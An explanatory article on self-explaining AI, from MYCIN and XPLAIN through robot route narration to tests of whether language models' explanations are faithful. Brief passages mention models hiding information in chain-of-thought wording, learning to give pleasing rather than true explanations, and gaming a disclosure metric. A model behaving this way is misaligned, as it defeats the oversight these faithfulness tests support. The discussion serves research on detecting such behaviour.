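# Self-explaining AI systems: justifying outputs at several levels of detail during and after learning

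## What a self-explaining system is

A self-explaining AI system makes a decision and also produces its own explanation of that decision. The decision may be a diagnosis, a label for a photograph, a robot's next move or an answer to a question. The explanation may be a sentence, a list of the inputs that counted most, a chain of rules or a description of what went on inside the program. Some systems can give the explanation in both a short form and a longer one.

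The usual alternative is post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method examines a finished model. LIME, a well-known example, explains a single prediction by changing the input slightly, observing how the output changes, and fitting a simple linear formula to the results. Camburu (2020) points out in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks* that a post-hoc method has no influence on the model it explains. A self-explanatory model contains one part that predicts and another that generates explanations. Engineers generally train the two together, so the explaining part influences the predicting part. This can reduce accuracy, but it can also improve it. Camburu cites a question-answering model that did better when it learned from explanations as well as answers.

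Neither post-hoc methods nor self-explaining models guarantee a true explanation. A post-hoc method that sees only inputs and outputs can pick up correlations that play no part in how the model works. A model that explains itself may carry into its explanations the same biases that made people want an explanation. So we have to ask whether any such system's explanations reflect what it computes, as one early program's mostly did.

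### MYCIN and its chain of rules

MYCIN was a 1970s expert system that asked a physician questions about a patient with an infection, then recommended a diagnosis and treatment. Expert systems store a specialist's knowledge as a large set of if-then rules. One of MYCIN's rules was roughly that if the organism is gram-negative (a result of a laboratory staining test) and round, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that it is *Neisseria*. The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which measures how strongly to believe the conclusion if the conditions definitely hold.

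MYCIN worked backwards from goals. To identify an organism, it chose a rule that could establish the identity and checked the rule's conditions. Each unknown condition became a new goal, which the program pursued by applying other rules or asking the physician.

*Methods for Generating Explanations*, by Scott, Clancey and colleagues, includes part of a consultation with the program MYCIN. MYCIN's fifteenth question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. Instead of answering, the physician types WHY. MYCIN restates the question, then prints the rule it is trying to apply. The organism is already known to be gram-negative, rod-shaped and able to grow with or without oxygen. If the infection did not start in hospital, there is strong evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the *Enterobacteriaceae*, a family of bacteria.

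When the user asks WHY a second time, MYCIN moves one step up the chain. It explains that it is using the family to determine the organism's identity, and prints the rule that connects the two. HOW moves down the chain to show where a fact came from. For the fact about oxygen, MYCIN names the rule responsible and the certainty that rule gave. For the fact about staining, which the user supplied, it prints "You said so" and the number of the question.

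MYCIN took its answers from the history tree, a record it kept as it ran. Each node was a goal, stored with the questions and rules the program tried, whether each rule succeeded and, if one failed, which condition failed. MYCIN moved up the tree to answer WHY and down the tree to answer HOW. It also produced the English automatically. All the rules were made from a library of 60 building blocks, each with a template for translating it into English, so a new rule made from the same blocks needed no explanatory text of its own.

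This is about as close to a guaranteed true explanation as the field has come, because the sentences on the screen are translations of the rules that ran. However, the program could not read its interpreter, the code that decides which rule to try next. The programmers wrote what they knew about the interpreter into the explaining routines by hand, so a change to the interpreter could have left those routines describing the old one. The program also offered only one level of detail, the rule, so a user who wanted more detail got another rule.

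### Swartout's objection and XPLAIN

A true record of the steps can still leave out what a physician most wants to know. Swartout (1983) made this case in *XPLAIN* with the Digitalis Advisor, an MIT program that calculated doses of the heart drug digitalis. Much like MYCIN, the program explained itself by translating its own code and execution record into English. It described its handling of high blood calcium as setting a "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and adding the condition to a list of reasons.

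That explanation is accurate, but it leaves out the medical reason. Calcium makes other parts of the heart more likely to take over from its natural pacemaker. Digitalis has the same effect, and the two together can cause a lethal heart rhythm. The programmer knew this when writing the code, but the code runs correctly without it, so the program cannot include it in an explanation. A trace shows which rule fired but not why the rule holds. *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System* makes the same criticism of rules like MYCIN's, which one can justify only by appealing to deeper knowledge of disease.

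Swartout's remedy was to have a program, XPLAIN, write the advisor and record how it did so. XPLAIN starts with a domain model, which contains causal facts such as the effect of calcium on the heart, and domain principles, which are general methods. One such principle is that if a finding makes a drug's dangerous effects worse, one should check for the finding and reduce the dose if it is present.

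An automatic programmer begins with the goal "administer digitalis" and splits it into narrower goals, among them "anticipate toxicity". It then searches the facts for findings that fit the principle for that goal, finds high calcium and low potassium, and writes a step for each that reduces the dose. It keeps splitting goals until it reaches built-in operations such as addition. It saves the resulting tree of goals, linked to the facts and principles that produced it.

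When a physician then asks why the advisor wants the potassium level, XPLAIN prints the goal, the causal chain from low potassium to the dangerous rhythm, and the resulting cut in the dose. If the physician asks about calcium next, XPLAIN gives a shorter reply that points to the parallel with potassium. XPLAIN can draw on the middle steps of the reasoning. Swartout's earlier paper, *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, explains that these steps have been "compiled out" of ordinary code, so explanations drawn from the code are either too abstract or too specific.

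XPLAIN's justifications deserve belief because the program was actually built from those facts and principles. This requires someone to first write the facts and principles in a form that a machine can use to build the program, which nobody does for the systems that now dominate AI.

### Neural networks and how they learn

A neural network learns a task from raw data such as images or text, without a programmer spelling out how to do it. It converts the input into numbers and passes them through many layers of simple arithmetic. The network's weights, which can number in the billions, determine what the arithmetic does. During training, an algorithm sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error and shifting every weight slightly in the direction that reduces it.

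Once training ends, the weights stay fixed, while the activations, the numbers the network computes internally as it processes an input, change with each input. A checkpoint is a saved copy of the weights at one moment of training, so a researcher can use a series of checkpoints to examine the model as it was at each stage. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, typically on a smaller and more specialised set of examples. In reinforcement learning, the system acts without correct answers to copy, a reward signal scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

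Language models are networks trained to continue text. Many of them write intermediate text, called a chain of thought, before the final answer. The network generates this text word by word, just as it generates the answer, so its resemblance to a MYCIN trace, which was a printout of the rules that had run, can mislead.

No one writes a rule or records a reason at any point in this process. A trained network therefore has no history tree to read and no tree of design goals behind it. Its explanations have to come from somewhere else, so an explanation can be good without being true.

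### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it reflects what caused the output, and plausible to the degree that it convinces a human reader. Camburu warns that a network's written explanations can reassure users with sound arguments for the answer without reflecting how the network reached it.

Camburu retells a medical case that shows how this could go wrong. Researchers trained models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die. In the training data, patients with a history of asthma died less often, because hospitals knew they were at higher risk and treated them faster and more intensively. A model trained on such data can learn to treat asthma as lowering the risk. Suppose such a model rates a thirty-year-old woman with asthma as low-risk and gives the reason "young, with normal blood pressure". This reason is plausible, and a doctor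 would accept it at once, but it is false if the low score came from her asthma. The faithful explanation, "low risk because she has asthma", would seem absurd to the same doctor, which would expose the model's fault before anyone sent the patient home.

Faithfulness also differs from accuracy about the world. Camburu found that a network trained to explain its answers could produce contradictory explanations for the same picture, such as "there is a dog in the image" and "there is no dog in ...". Such a contradiction shows that something is wrong, but not whether the explanations misdescribe a sound process or accurately describe a muddled one. Telling these apart requires intervening rather than reading the explanations more closely, for example by changing one thing in the input and checking whether the answer and the explanation change with it.

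### Elton's proposal for confidence in both outputs

In *Self-explaining AI as an alternative to interpretable AI*, Elton (2020) tried to identify what a network would need for its explanations to deserve trust. He doubted that simple, readable models could replace large networks on messy data such as images and language. He argued that people's minds are not readable either, yet we trust one another's explanations as long as we believe they match how the decision was made.

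Elton's example is a pair of published networks that classify lung nodules. Each gives a diagnosis along with scores for visual features that radiologists use, such as how round or spiky the nodule is. The developers of both networks present the scores as an explanation of the diagnosis. Elton objects that they offer no evidence that the two are linked. The scores and the diagnosis branch off from a shared layer, and the diagnosis may rest on something that the scores leave out.

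He proposes to measure the link. Let L₁ to L_N be the activations in the shared layer, D the diagnosis and A_j one of the visual features. The relatedness of the feature to the diagnosis is then

R(A_j) = Σᵢ MI(Lᵢ, D) × MI(Lᵢ, A_j)

where MI is mutual information, a statistic that is zero when knowing one quantity says nothing about the other and grows as the dependence grows. The score is high when the activations that carry information about the diagnosis also carry information about the feature. A low score would be bad news for the explanation. A high one proves less than it seems to, because a large nodule might be both spikier and more often cancerous, and the activations would then track both even if the diagnosis made no use of spikiness. Elton himself cautions against reading the measure as a flow of information through the network.

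He also suggests a cruder check, which is to train a second model to predict the diagnosis from the feature scores alone. If this model is less accurate than the network, the network must be using something besides those scores. Equal accuracy shows little, since equally accurate models can work in quite different ways.

Elton also wants separate confidence levels for the decision and the explanation, so that a system can report near-certainty that a nodule is malignant but much less confidence in the reason. One way to estimate the uncertainty with little computation is to run the network repeatedly, switching off random parts each time, and measure how much the outputs vary. The last component is a warning when an input lies outside the range of the training data, where neither the decision nor the explanation deserves much trust.

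All this is a sketch of a design, and the confidence level on the explanation is ambiguous. In the lung example, scatter in the spikiness score shows how sure the network is that the nodule is spiky, but not how sure anyone should be that spikiness led to the diagnosis.

### Goals for 2040 and six levels of ability

Research planners in the United States set a much broader target. CRA's *A Research Roadmap for Self-Aware Learning* sets 2040 as the date by which all AI systems should be capable of explaining both what they take to be true of the world and how they reasoned in a particular case. There are three milestones on the way:

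- after 5 years, methods that learn accurate and explainable models from data whose features already mean something to people;
- after 10 years, interpretable or explainable models as a requirement in all high-risk applications;
- after 15 years, algorithms that explain their actions effectively.

The roadmap looks about twenty years ahead, which puts the first of these milestones near 2025 and the second near 2030. It defines an explanation as a presentation that lets a person predict how the system will respond if the query changes, which can be tested. The milestones are less precise, and the roadmap gives no measure for "effectively".

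*Self-Explainability in Self-Adaptive and Self-Organising Systems* (Beyer, Wisy and Tomforde, 2026), a review from Kiel University, examines progress in building self-explaining systems. The reviewers searched four digital libraries for work published after 2000 and found 507 papers. They narrowed these to 154 by screening titles and abstracts, then to 105 by reading the full texts. Only 56 of the 105 defined explainability, explicitly or implicitly.

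The review defines self-explainability as the ability to generate and output explanations of behaviour at runtime. An explanation of behaviour must contain the features that mattered, at least one reason, and the steps that the behaviour took. This excludes heat maps and rankings of important inputs, which leave the user to supply the reason. The definition allows a separate component on top of the system to explain it, which is a looser reading of "self" than requiring the deciding system to explain itself. Even so, only 24 of the papers qualified, and Beyer and colleagues admit to some leniency in the count.

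They then propose six levels, modelled on the levels of autonomy for vehicles.

| Level | Name | What the system can do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No explainability | Gives no explanation in the sense of the definition |
| 1 | Explainability | An explanation exists and a user can get at it at runtime |
| 2 | Self-explainability | Recognises behaviour that needs explaining and explains it unprompted |
| 3 | Target-specific | Tailors explanations to end users, developers or other systems |
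| 4 | Adaptable | Improves its explanations, or deepens them when a user asks |
| 5 | Full | Explains all its behaviour, past, present, future and hypothetical, to every relevant audience |

These levels grade a system's ability to explain itself, not how detailed its explanations are. A physician could follow MYCIN's reasoning rule by rule, but MYCIN explained itself only when someone typed a command, and by the review's criteria a system that waits for requests reaches Level 1 at most. A Level 2 system might offer only a single sentence, as long as it did so unprompted and at the right moment. Detail becomes a criterion only at Level 4, where the system must be able to elaborate.

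No working system in the review is above Level 2. The work at higher levels is conceptual, though some of it has a partial prototype. The text of the review singles out one design, MAB-EX, as reaching Level 4 in concept. MAB-EX would monitor a system, analyse its behaviour, build an explanation from an abstract model and present it in a form suited to the recipient, but its developers have implemented far less than this.

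Beyer and colleagues also found no accepted standard, formal or informal, for evaluating self-explanations. The measures in the papers they read include faithfulness, readability, coherence and efficiency, and each team chooses those that suit its own case. None of the self-explaining systems had been tested for robustness, meaning whether the explanation stays stable under small changes.

The definition itself doesn't require faithfulness either. In one of the 24 qualifying papers, a language model judges whether a web address is a phishing attempt and justifies its verdict in at most forty words. The system is classed as Level 1 whether or not that justification has any connection to how the model reached the verdict.

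## Choosing which levels of detail to offer

Researchers use the word "level" for at least four separate things, and a designer has to choose a level for each. A delivery robot that searches a map of its building for the shortest route can illustrate all four.

### Four meanings of "level"

The scope of an explanation is how much of the system's behaviour it covers. Researchers call an explanation local if it covers one decision, as in "I crossed the bridge on this trip because the other way was longer", and global if it covers every decision, as in "I always take the shortest route on my map".

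Granularity is how finely the explanation divides the process. The robot could explain a trip in one sentence, describe it corridor by corridor, or describe each part of its program that helped plan it.

The neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. The computational level describes the problem the system solves, here finding the shortest route between two offices. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, such as extending several candidate routes from the starting point and dropping those that grow too long. The implementational level describes the machinery that runs it, such as the robot's processor and memory.

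Reading difficulty depends on vocabulary and sentence structure. "The bridge was the shortest way" and "the path via the bridge had the minimum total length" give the same reason in wording suited to different readers.

An explanation can change along one of these dimensions without changing along the others. "It finds the shortest route" describes the robot's problem, and "it extends candidate routes and drops the long ones" describes its procedure. Both are single sentences that cover every trip and are fairly easy to read, so they differ only in Marr's level. Splitting the procedure into forty steps would then change only the granularity.

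Carelessly simplifying an explanation's wording can also change its content. Suppose the robot avoids the bridge whenever the nearby elevator is out of service. An editor might drop that condition to make the explanation easier to read, and it would then be wrong about some trips.

### One route told in several ways

Rosenthal, Selvaraj and Veloso (2016), in *Verbalization*, built adjustable detail into a working robot. CoBot is a mobile service robot at Carnegie Mellon University that escorts visitors and carries objects between offices. Verbalization is their term for a robot turning its own experience into language, and the verbalization space is the range of accounts it could give of the same experience. The space has three settings:

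- **Abstraction** is the vocabulary. Level 1 uses the robot's raw coordinates, Level 2 uses distances, times and angles, Level 3 uses left turns, right turns and straight stretches, and Level 4 uses landmarks such as offices, corridors and kitchens.
- **Locality** is the part of the route that the account covers, which can be the whole route, one building or floor, or the area around a single point.
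- **Specificity** is the number of details. A General Picture covers the route in one go, a Summary has one entry per floor, and a Detailed Narrative covers every stretch between turns.

In this scheme, a "global" account covers one whole trip. It is still a local explanation in the usual sense, because it covers only that trip.

The program starts with a route, a labelled map and the three settings. It picks the vocabulary, labels each point on the route with nearby landmarks, and selects the part of the route that the user cares about. It then divides that part into segments, using more segments for higher specificity, and fills in a sentence template for each one. Finally, it joins the sentences.

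In one example, CoBot travels from Office 3201 on the third floor to Office 7416 on the seventh, and a researcher wants a Detailed Narrative of the whole route in landmarks. The program merges neighbouring points that share a label, which leaves seven segments. For the 3200 corridor segment, the matching template produces "I went through the 3200 corridor".

In another example, a person who accompanied the robot wants to know only how far they went on the seventh floor. CoBot replies, "I traveled 56.18 meters and took 75 seconds on the 7th floor."

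These two examples differ in all three settings, so they don't show what each setting does alone. *Verbalization of Service Robot Experience as Explanations in Language* (Selvaraj, 2017) lists the information that belongs at each combination of abstraction and specificity. The two middle rows below apply its rules to the same trip.

| Vocabulary | Part of the route | Specificity | CoBot's account |
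|---|---|---|---|
| Landmarks | Whole route | Detailed Narrative | Started at Office 3201, went along the 3200 corridor, took the elevator to the seventh floor, crossed the bridge, passed the kitchen, went along the 7400 corridor, reached Office 7416 |
| Landmarks | Whole route | Summary | Went from Office 3201 to the third-floor elevator, then from the seventh-floor elevator to Office 7416 |
| Landmarks | Seventh floor | Summary | Went from the elevator to Office 7416 |
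| Distances and times | Seventh floor | General Picture | Travelled 56.18 metres in 75 seconds |

A Summary and a General Picture are the same on a single floor, so each row changes only one setting from the row above. The last account is among the shortest, but it includes a distance and a time that the longest one lacks. So a user who asks for "more detail" could want any of several things.

Rosenthal and colleagues ran the program on 24 routes with all 36 combinations of settings. Detailed Narratives averaged between 55 and 104 words depending on the vocabulary, Summaries 14 to 21 and General Pictures 10 to 18. In the two shorter forms, landmarks took more words than distances or turns, so the most abstract vocabulary did not give the shortest account. The experiment shows that the settings change the text, but it measured only the content of the narratives and didn't test whether listeners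 understood the robot better.

CoBot's accounts have some of MYCIN's reliability because a template can state only what the labelled route contains. But that route may be the one the robot planned or the one it travelled, and the times may be expected or actual. Rosenthal and colleagues did not yet distinguish future from past tense, so "took 75 seconds" could be an estimate from the plan, which would be false if someone had blocked the corridor.

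The accounts also leave out reasons in all 36 combinations. Selvaraj says a robot describes its route when it names the street it took, and explains the route when it adds that this street was the shortest path. The Kiel review of self-explaining systems defines an explanation as containing at least one reason, so by that definition even CoBot's longest narrative is not an explanation.

### Letting the user's question choose

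Few passengers will ask a robot for an explanation by naming a setting such as abstraction Level 4. Veloso (2017) lists more natural questions for CoBot, and several of them correspond to settings. The answer to "Which path did you take?" should include landmarks and a fair amount of detail. A total time is enough to answer "How long did it take to arrive here?", and "What happened by the elevator?" limits the locality to one spot. The list also includes "Why are you late?", which no combination of settings can answer.

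In *Dynamic generation and refinement of robot verbalization*, Perera, Selvaraj and colleagues (2016) studied how people ask for different accounts in conversation. They used the results to train a model that maps a user's words to a point in the verbalization space. For example, someone who has just heard the distance travelled on the seventh floor might ask about the rest of the trip. The robot would then need to widen the locality but could keep the same vocabulary. Users don't have to learn the settings, and they can ask again if the model maps a request to the wrong point.

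Later work took robot narration beyond routes and templates. In *Autonomous Narration of Humanoid Robot Kitchen Task Experience*, Zhu, Perera and colleagues present a verbalization system for a humanoid kitchen robot. RONAR, the system in *I Can Tell What I Am Doing* (2024), uses a large language model to narrate a robot's experience from several kinds of sensor data. Its narrations announce what the robot is doing and help people analyse failures, and the paper reports that they made recovery from failures more efficient.

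That result is evidence that narration is useful, but not that it is faithful. A language model that writes freely can add a plausible detail that the robot never recorded, whereas CoBot's templates cannot. Writing freely makes a narration more readable, but it also makes each phrase harder to trace back to the data.

### Levels based on the kind of cause

*Levels of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Human-Aligned Conversational Explanations* (Dazeley, Vamplew and colleagues, 2021) sorts explanations by the kind of cause they give. It adapts its levels from research on how much intention lies behind an animal's actions. For example, a monkey might move towards a patch of bright colour because it saw something that looked like fruit. Adding that it wanted something sweet also explains its motive.

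Their main example is a self-driving car, prompted by a crash in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian crossing the road. They illustrate the levels with answers that a car might give after such a crash.

| Level | What the explanation refers to | What the car might answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reactive | What the system perceived at that moment | It did not recognise a person pushing a bicycle |
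| Disposition | Its own goals, beliefs or memories | It was staying in the right lane because its exit was near |
| Social | What it took others to be thinking or intending | It believed that the person was giving way |
| Cultural | What it took others to expect of it | It believed that it had right of way and that the person would expect it to continue |
| Meta | How it produced or chose the explanation | How it concluded that the person was giving way |

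These levels don't determine how long an explanation is. The car could give its social explanation in one sentence or in a report that traces every movement of the pedestrian. The levels add the reasons that the verbalization space lacks, and they distinguish the kinds of reasons that a vague "why" could refer to. A passenger who asks why the car wanted to be in that lane is asking about its goals, so a list of the objects it detected wouldn't answer the question.

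Dazeley and colleagues considered Marr's levels as an alternative. They objected that Marr's scheme classifies ways of computing a decision, while they wanted a scheme for generating explanations. They also found the division into local and global explanations too simple, because explaining one decision may require general information about a component that influenced it.

Their scheme usefully limits which explanations a system should offer. An explanation in terms of goals makes sense only if the system has goals that could have been different. An ordinary image classifier has only the built-in task of classifying, so explaining its outputs in terms of goals would add little. To give a social explanation, the car must state how its module's prediction about pedestrians affected its own decision. If it reports only the prediction, Dazeley and colleagues count the explanation as reactive.

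A language model can write "I believed the pedestrian would stop" for any car, including one that makes no predictions about pedestrians. For such a car, this explanation would sound more human than a list of detected objects but be less faithful. Designers should therefore check that a system has the component an explanation refers to, and that the component affected the decision, before letting the system explain itself at that level.

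The real crash shows that plausible answers can easily miss the cause. Dazeley and colleagues cite preliminary findings that the Uber car detected the pedestrian six seconds before impact. With 1.3 seconds left, it determined that it needed to brake hard, but its emergency braking was not enabled. They explicitly do not claim that their answers explain this particular crash, and they allow for incorrect settings and mechanical faults. Still, an owner might have accepted any of the first four answers in the table, though none of them mentions the brakes.

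The paper addresses this kind of problem with the meta level, which describes how the system arrived at its explanation so that a person can check the explanation against the decision. According to the paper, this account should be accurate because it would interpret the process directly, with no reward for pleasing the listener. This remains an aim, since the paper leaves building such a system to others. An engineer would still need evidence that the meta-explanation described the process correctly.

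### What people gain from more detail

Nigro, Gunes and colleagues (2026) tested in *HiBRIDGE* whether people benefit from explanations that follow a decision step by step. Their robot joins group conversations and chooses whom to address and what type of remark to make. One version of its neural network picks a combination, such as a question to the whole group, in a single step. The hierarchical version chooses separately whether to address one person or everyone, whether to start a topic or respond, and which type of remark to use.

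The explanations are post-hoc. The researchers fitted decision trees, chains of simple tests on the input, to imitate the networks' choices. They fitted one tree to the single-step network and one to each choice in the hierarchical network. The language model GPT-5.4 then turned the path through the tree or trees into ordinary English.

Twenty people recruited online watched 14 short clips of the robot talking with two people. They rated explanations from both versions and tried to predict the robot's next move with and without an explanation. They also compared the two explanations side by side.

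In 80 side-by-side comparisons, participants picked the hierarchical explanation 45 times and the single-step one 23 times, called the two equally good 7 times and rejected both 5 times. The preference for the hierarchical version was statistically significant (p = 0.014).

The other measures did not support it. Average satisfaction was 3.59 for hierarchical explanations and 3.34 for single-step ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance in a group this small. On the researchers' own questions about clarity and usefulness, the averages were 4.28 and 4.18, again not a significant difference. These results are weaker than the claim in the paper's abstract that participants rated the hierarchical explanations as more helpful.

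Participants predicted the robot's behavior about as well with no explanation as with either type. Nigro and colleagues suggest that the task may have been too hard, since several remarks are often reasonable at the same point in a conversation, and that people may have needed longer to learn the robot's habits. Both reasons are plausible, but the study gives no evidence that the explanation people preferred taught them more about the system.

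People may have preferred the hierarchical explanations as much for their extra information as for their structure, because these explanations drew on several tree paths and single-step explanations drew on only one. The trees also imitate the network's choices but may reach them for different reasons. Across three sets of recorded conversations, splitting the decision into steps had no significant effect on how well the networks predicted suitable behaviour, so designers may be able to get the intermediate steps without losing accuracy.

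### Detail, trust and wrong answers

Whether people like an explanation matters most when the system is wrong. Rosenthal and colleagues cite earlier studies, including work by Bussone and colleagues on medical decision support, which found that explanations increase people's trust in machine-learning applications. They also cite Kulesza and colleagues for evidence that explanations improve users' mental models, meaning their ideas of how a program behaves. A better mental model should help someone catch a mistake, but a person who trusts the system more because its reasons are convincing may accept a wrong answer they would otherwise have questioned.

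Dazeley and colleagues hope that deeper explanations would correct people's expectations of AI systems, so that people could better judge when to trust a system and when to take over. But they also warn that if developers score explanations by how well users accept them, a system that learns from those scores will learn to give satisfying explanations, whether or not they are true.

They add that a system can mislead without any such incentive. They take from the philosopher Paul Grice the rule that a speaker in a good conversation says only as much as the listener needs, but leaving things out can cause a misunderstanding. The facts in the reassuring reason in the pneumonia case are true, but it misleads by omitting the asthma.

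A longer explanation would help the doctor only if the added detail filled that gap. Ten more normal test results would make the explanation fuller but also make the wrong score more convincing, so I would put little weight on satisfaction ratings when choosing a level of detail. It would be better to give people a mix of correct and incorrect outputs, vary the explanation, and count how many incorrect outputs they accept and how many correct ones they reject.

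### Costs and audiences

Different groups need different things from the same system. Dazeley and colleagues cite a draft standard on transparency from a working group at the IEEE, an engineering association. The draft distinguishes users, safety certifiers, accident investigators, lawyers and expert witnesses, and the wider public.

Scope is the easiest choice to match to an audience. A person affected by a decision usually needs an explanation of that decision. A safety certifier has to judge situations that haven't happened yet, so explanations of past decisions aren't enough. The certifier needs a global explanation, which is harder to get right because it has to hold for untested inputs.

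Vocabulary involves a different trade-off. Coordinates come straight from CoBot's map and suit its developers, but they mean little to a visitor. Landmarks suit visitors, but somebody has to label the map first. Selvaraj considered labelling by hand impractical for large or changing environments, so he trained a neural network to recognise from a camera image which floor the robot had reached. It made no mistakes on a newly collected test set. Automatic labelling can still introduce errors, and if the network names the wrong floor, the template will state it as fact.

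CoBot's Detailed Narratives are several times as long as its General Pictures, which is reasonable for a researcher looking for a fault but tiresome for someone waiting for a parcel. An account of only part of the route takes less time to hear but can leave out the cause of a delay. If the robot was held up for ten minutes at the third-floor elevator, an accurate account of the seventh floor would not tell the person waiting there why it was late.

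Marr's levels matter most after a failure. A passenger may be satisfied with an explanation at the level of goals, such as that the car was heading for its exit. An accident investigator has to examine the procedure and the machinery. In the Uber case, for example, knowing the goal and the detected objects would not have revealed that emergency braking was off.

Simple wording suits the widest audience, but someone has to check that each simplified version keeps the conditions that make the original true. Each extra level of detail also needs checking, because a short explanation and a long one can contradict each other. For most users, a sensible default is a short explanation of the current decision, with more detail available on request. The short version should include the main cause even when that cause sounds odd, because a user who is given a reassuring reason instead may never ask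 for the rest.

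## Testing whether an explanation is faithful

A short explanation can include the main cause of a decision only if someone has identified that cause. Researchers can't look it up in a neural network, so they change something, such as a word in the input or a number inside the network, and observe what happens to the answer and the explanation.

### Why there is no answer key

Researchers can check a model's answers against a fixed list of correct ones, but they can't check its explanations this way, because the correct explanation depends on which model is explaining itself. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (Cheah, Siegel and colleagues, 2026) uses the example of Jordan, who stayed late at the office to finish a colleague's report. The model has to say whether Jordan did this to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose it answers "to be helpful", but switches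 to "to take credit" when a researcher adds that Jordan "secretly" stayed late. An explanation that cites the secrecy is then faithful. The same explanation would be unfaithful from a second model that answers "to take credit" with or without the added word, because the word made no difference to its answer.

Several datasets include explanations written by people, but these don't show whether a model's explanation is faithful. They give a person's reasons for the correct answer, and a model may reach that answer through an accidental pattern in its training data. People also can't judge faithfulness by reading an explanation. *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations* (Parcalabescu and Frank, 2023) points out that a judge would need to understand how billions of parameters interact to produce one prediction.

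A single decision can have several correct explanations. Suppose a lending program approves anyone with either a high income or large savings, and an applicant has both. A method that looks for the smallest sufficient set of inputs could return "high income" alone or "large savings" alone. A method based on Shapley values, which divide credit among the inputs, would give half to each. All of these explanations are correct. Camburu shows that these two common types of method implicitly target different kinds of correct explanation, and that sometimes neither kind gives a complete view of the decision. A researcher who grades one type against the other will therefore mark correct explanations as wrong.

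A key made for one model can also go out of date. Before training a model further, Cheah and colleagues recorded which added words changed its answers, and they warn that the training may have made some of those records wrong.

### Reporting a cause and being a cause

Researchers use "faithful" for two properties. *The Probabilities Also Matter* (Siegel, Heess and colleagues, 2024) calls an explanation explanatorily faithful if it reports what drove the decision, and causally faithful if the decision also depends on the explanation.

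MYCIN's explanations reported how it reached its conclusions, but the conclusions didn't depend on the explanations, since the program would have reached the same conclusions if nobody had asked it to explain them. A language model that answers first and explains afterwards can't have used the explanation to choose the answer, though the explanation may still be accurate. A chain of thought comes before the answer, so the answer can depend on it.

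Even if a model's answer depends on its written explanation, the explanation may not be accurate. The model could learn to use ordinary words with private meanings, or encode hidden information in its choice of wording. A person reading the explanation would then learn little about the reasons for the answer.

To test whether an answer depends on the chain of thought, researchers edit the chain and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues cut it short, inserted a mistake, reworded it or replaced it with dots. If the answer stays the same after a mistake is inserted, the model probably didn't need that step. But a model can often answer an easy question without the written reasoning, and the text might still correctly describe how it did so. The tests below mostly concern whether the explanation is accurate, which is what matters when it is given after a decision.

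### Deleting the cited input

The simplest test is for explanations that highlight part of the input. DeYoung and colleagues measure comprehensiveness by deleting the highlighted words and recording how far the probability of the original answer falls. They measure sufficiency by keeping only the highlighted words and recording how much of that probability remains.

Suppose a model gives a film review a 90% chance of being positive and highlights "superb" as the reason. Removing that word lowers the probability to 35%, and keeping only that word gives 85%. Both results support the explanation.

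The deletion test can miss words that the model used. If a review calls a film "superb and unforgettable", deleting "superb" might barely change the probability because "unforgettable" is enough to keep it high, even if the model used both words. Deletion also leaves broken sentences unlike anything in the training data, so the probability may fall because the text is odd. A model that highlights every word will always do well, since deleting everything removes the evidence and keeping everything preserves it. Researchers therefore need to limit how much a model can highlight, or compare the result with deleting the same number of words at random.

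A written explanation has no highlighted words to delete, so Atanasova and colleagues built a new input from the reasons in the explanation and checked whether the model still gave the same answer. Parcalabescu and Frank note that this test requires handwritten rules for each dataset. The test classed up to 14% of explanations as unfaithful on one dataset and up to 40% on another. This gap did not appear when Atanasova and colleagues tested the same datasets by inserting words, and the handwritten rules may account for some of it.

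### Inserting a word

In Atanasova and colleagues' better-known test, the researcher runs the model before and after inserting a word into the input. If the answer changes, the word must have affected it, so a faithful explanation of the new answer should mention the word. The disclosure rate is the share of answer-changing words that the explanations mention.

The inserted words can come from a helper model trained to find insertions that change the answer, or they can be adjectives and adverbs chosen at random. Siegel, Heess and colleagues (2025), in *Verbosity Tradeoffs and the Impact of Scale*, chose words at random, then used a language model to keep the 5% of edited sentences that sounded most natural. They also turned off the randomness in the models' outputs, so any change in the answer came from the inserted word.

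In one of their examples, an older man sweeps the ground while another person enters a building. The model, Qwen2.5-72B, had to decide whether it follows that the man is outdoors. It was 99.8% confident that the text left this open. After the researchers changed "the building" to "the greyish building", it was 93.8% confident that he was outdoors. It explained that sweeping the ground implies being outdoors, which sounds sensible but gives readers no sign that "greyish" had changed the answer.

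Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. Software usually checks only for the inserted word itself, so "the colour is irrelevant, though the building is greyish" would count as a mention, while "drab" would not. Siegel and colleagues tried using language models to judge mentions instead, but early results suggested that this would introduce other errors. An inserted word can also shift the model's focus to another part of the sentence. An explanation that cites that part would fail the test despite being partly right.

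The test can show whether the model discloses the effect of "greyish", but not whether it gave the real reasons for its answer to the original sentence. Researchers insert single adjectives and adverbs, so the results provide little evidence about the nouns, numbers or names that might matter more in practice. If the input already contains a sufficient reason, adding another may not change the answer.

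The most basic problem is that a model can get a perfect disclosure rate by repeating its entire input as the explanation.

### Correlating influence with mention

In 2024, Siegel and colleagues designed the Correlational Counterfactual Test (CCT) to remove this loophole. A useful explanation has to mention words that influenced the answer more often than words that didn't. CCT therefore includes every insertion, whether or not it changed the answer, and measures the correlation between how much an insertion influenced the answer and whether the explanation mentions it.

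Influence here is half the sum of the absolute changes in the model's probabilities. In one example, the text describes people in a carriage pulled by four horses, and the model has to say whether the horses are scrawny. Llama 2 70B gave 0.1% to "yes", 75.0% to "can't tell" and 23.6% to "no". When the researchers inserted the word "joyous" to describe the horses, these became 0.1%, 4.9% and 94.4%. The changes are 0, 70.1 and 70.8 percentage points, so the influence is about 0.70. The explanation, "The horses are joyous, so they are not scrawny", includes the inserted word, so its mention score is 1. CCT is the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between influence and mention scores over many insertions.

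Measuring changes in probability avoids an arbitrary cut-off. An insertion that raises an answer's probability from 49% to 51% may change the model's choice, while one that raises it from 1% to 49% may not, even though its effect is much larger.

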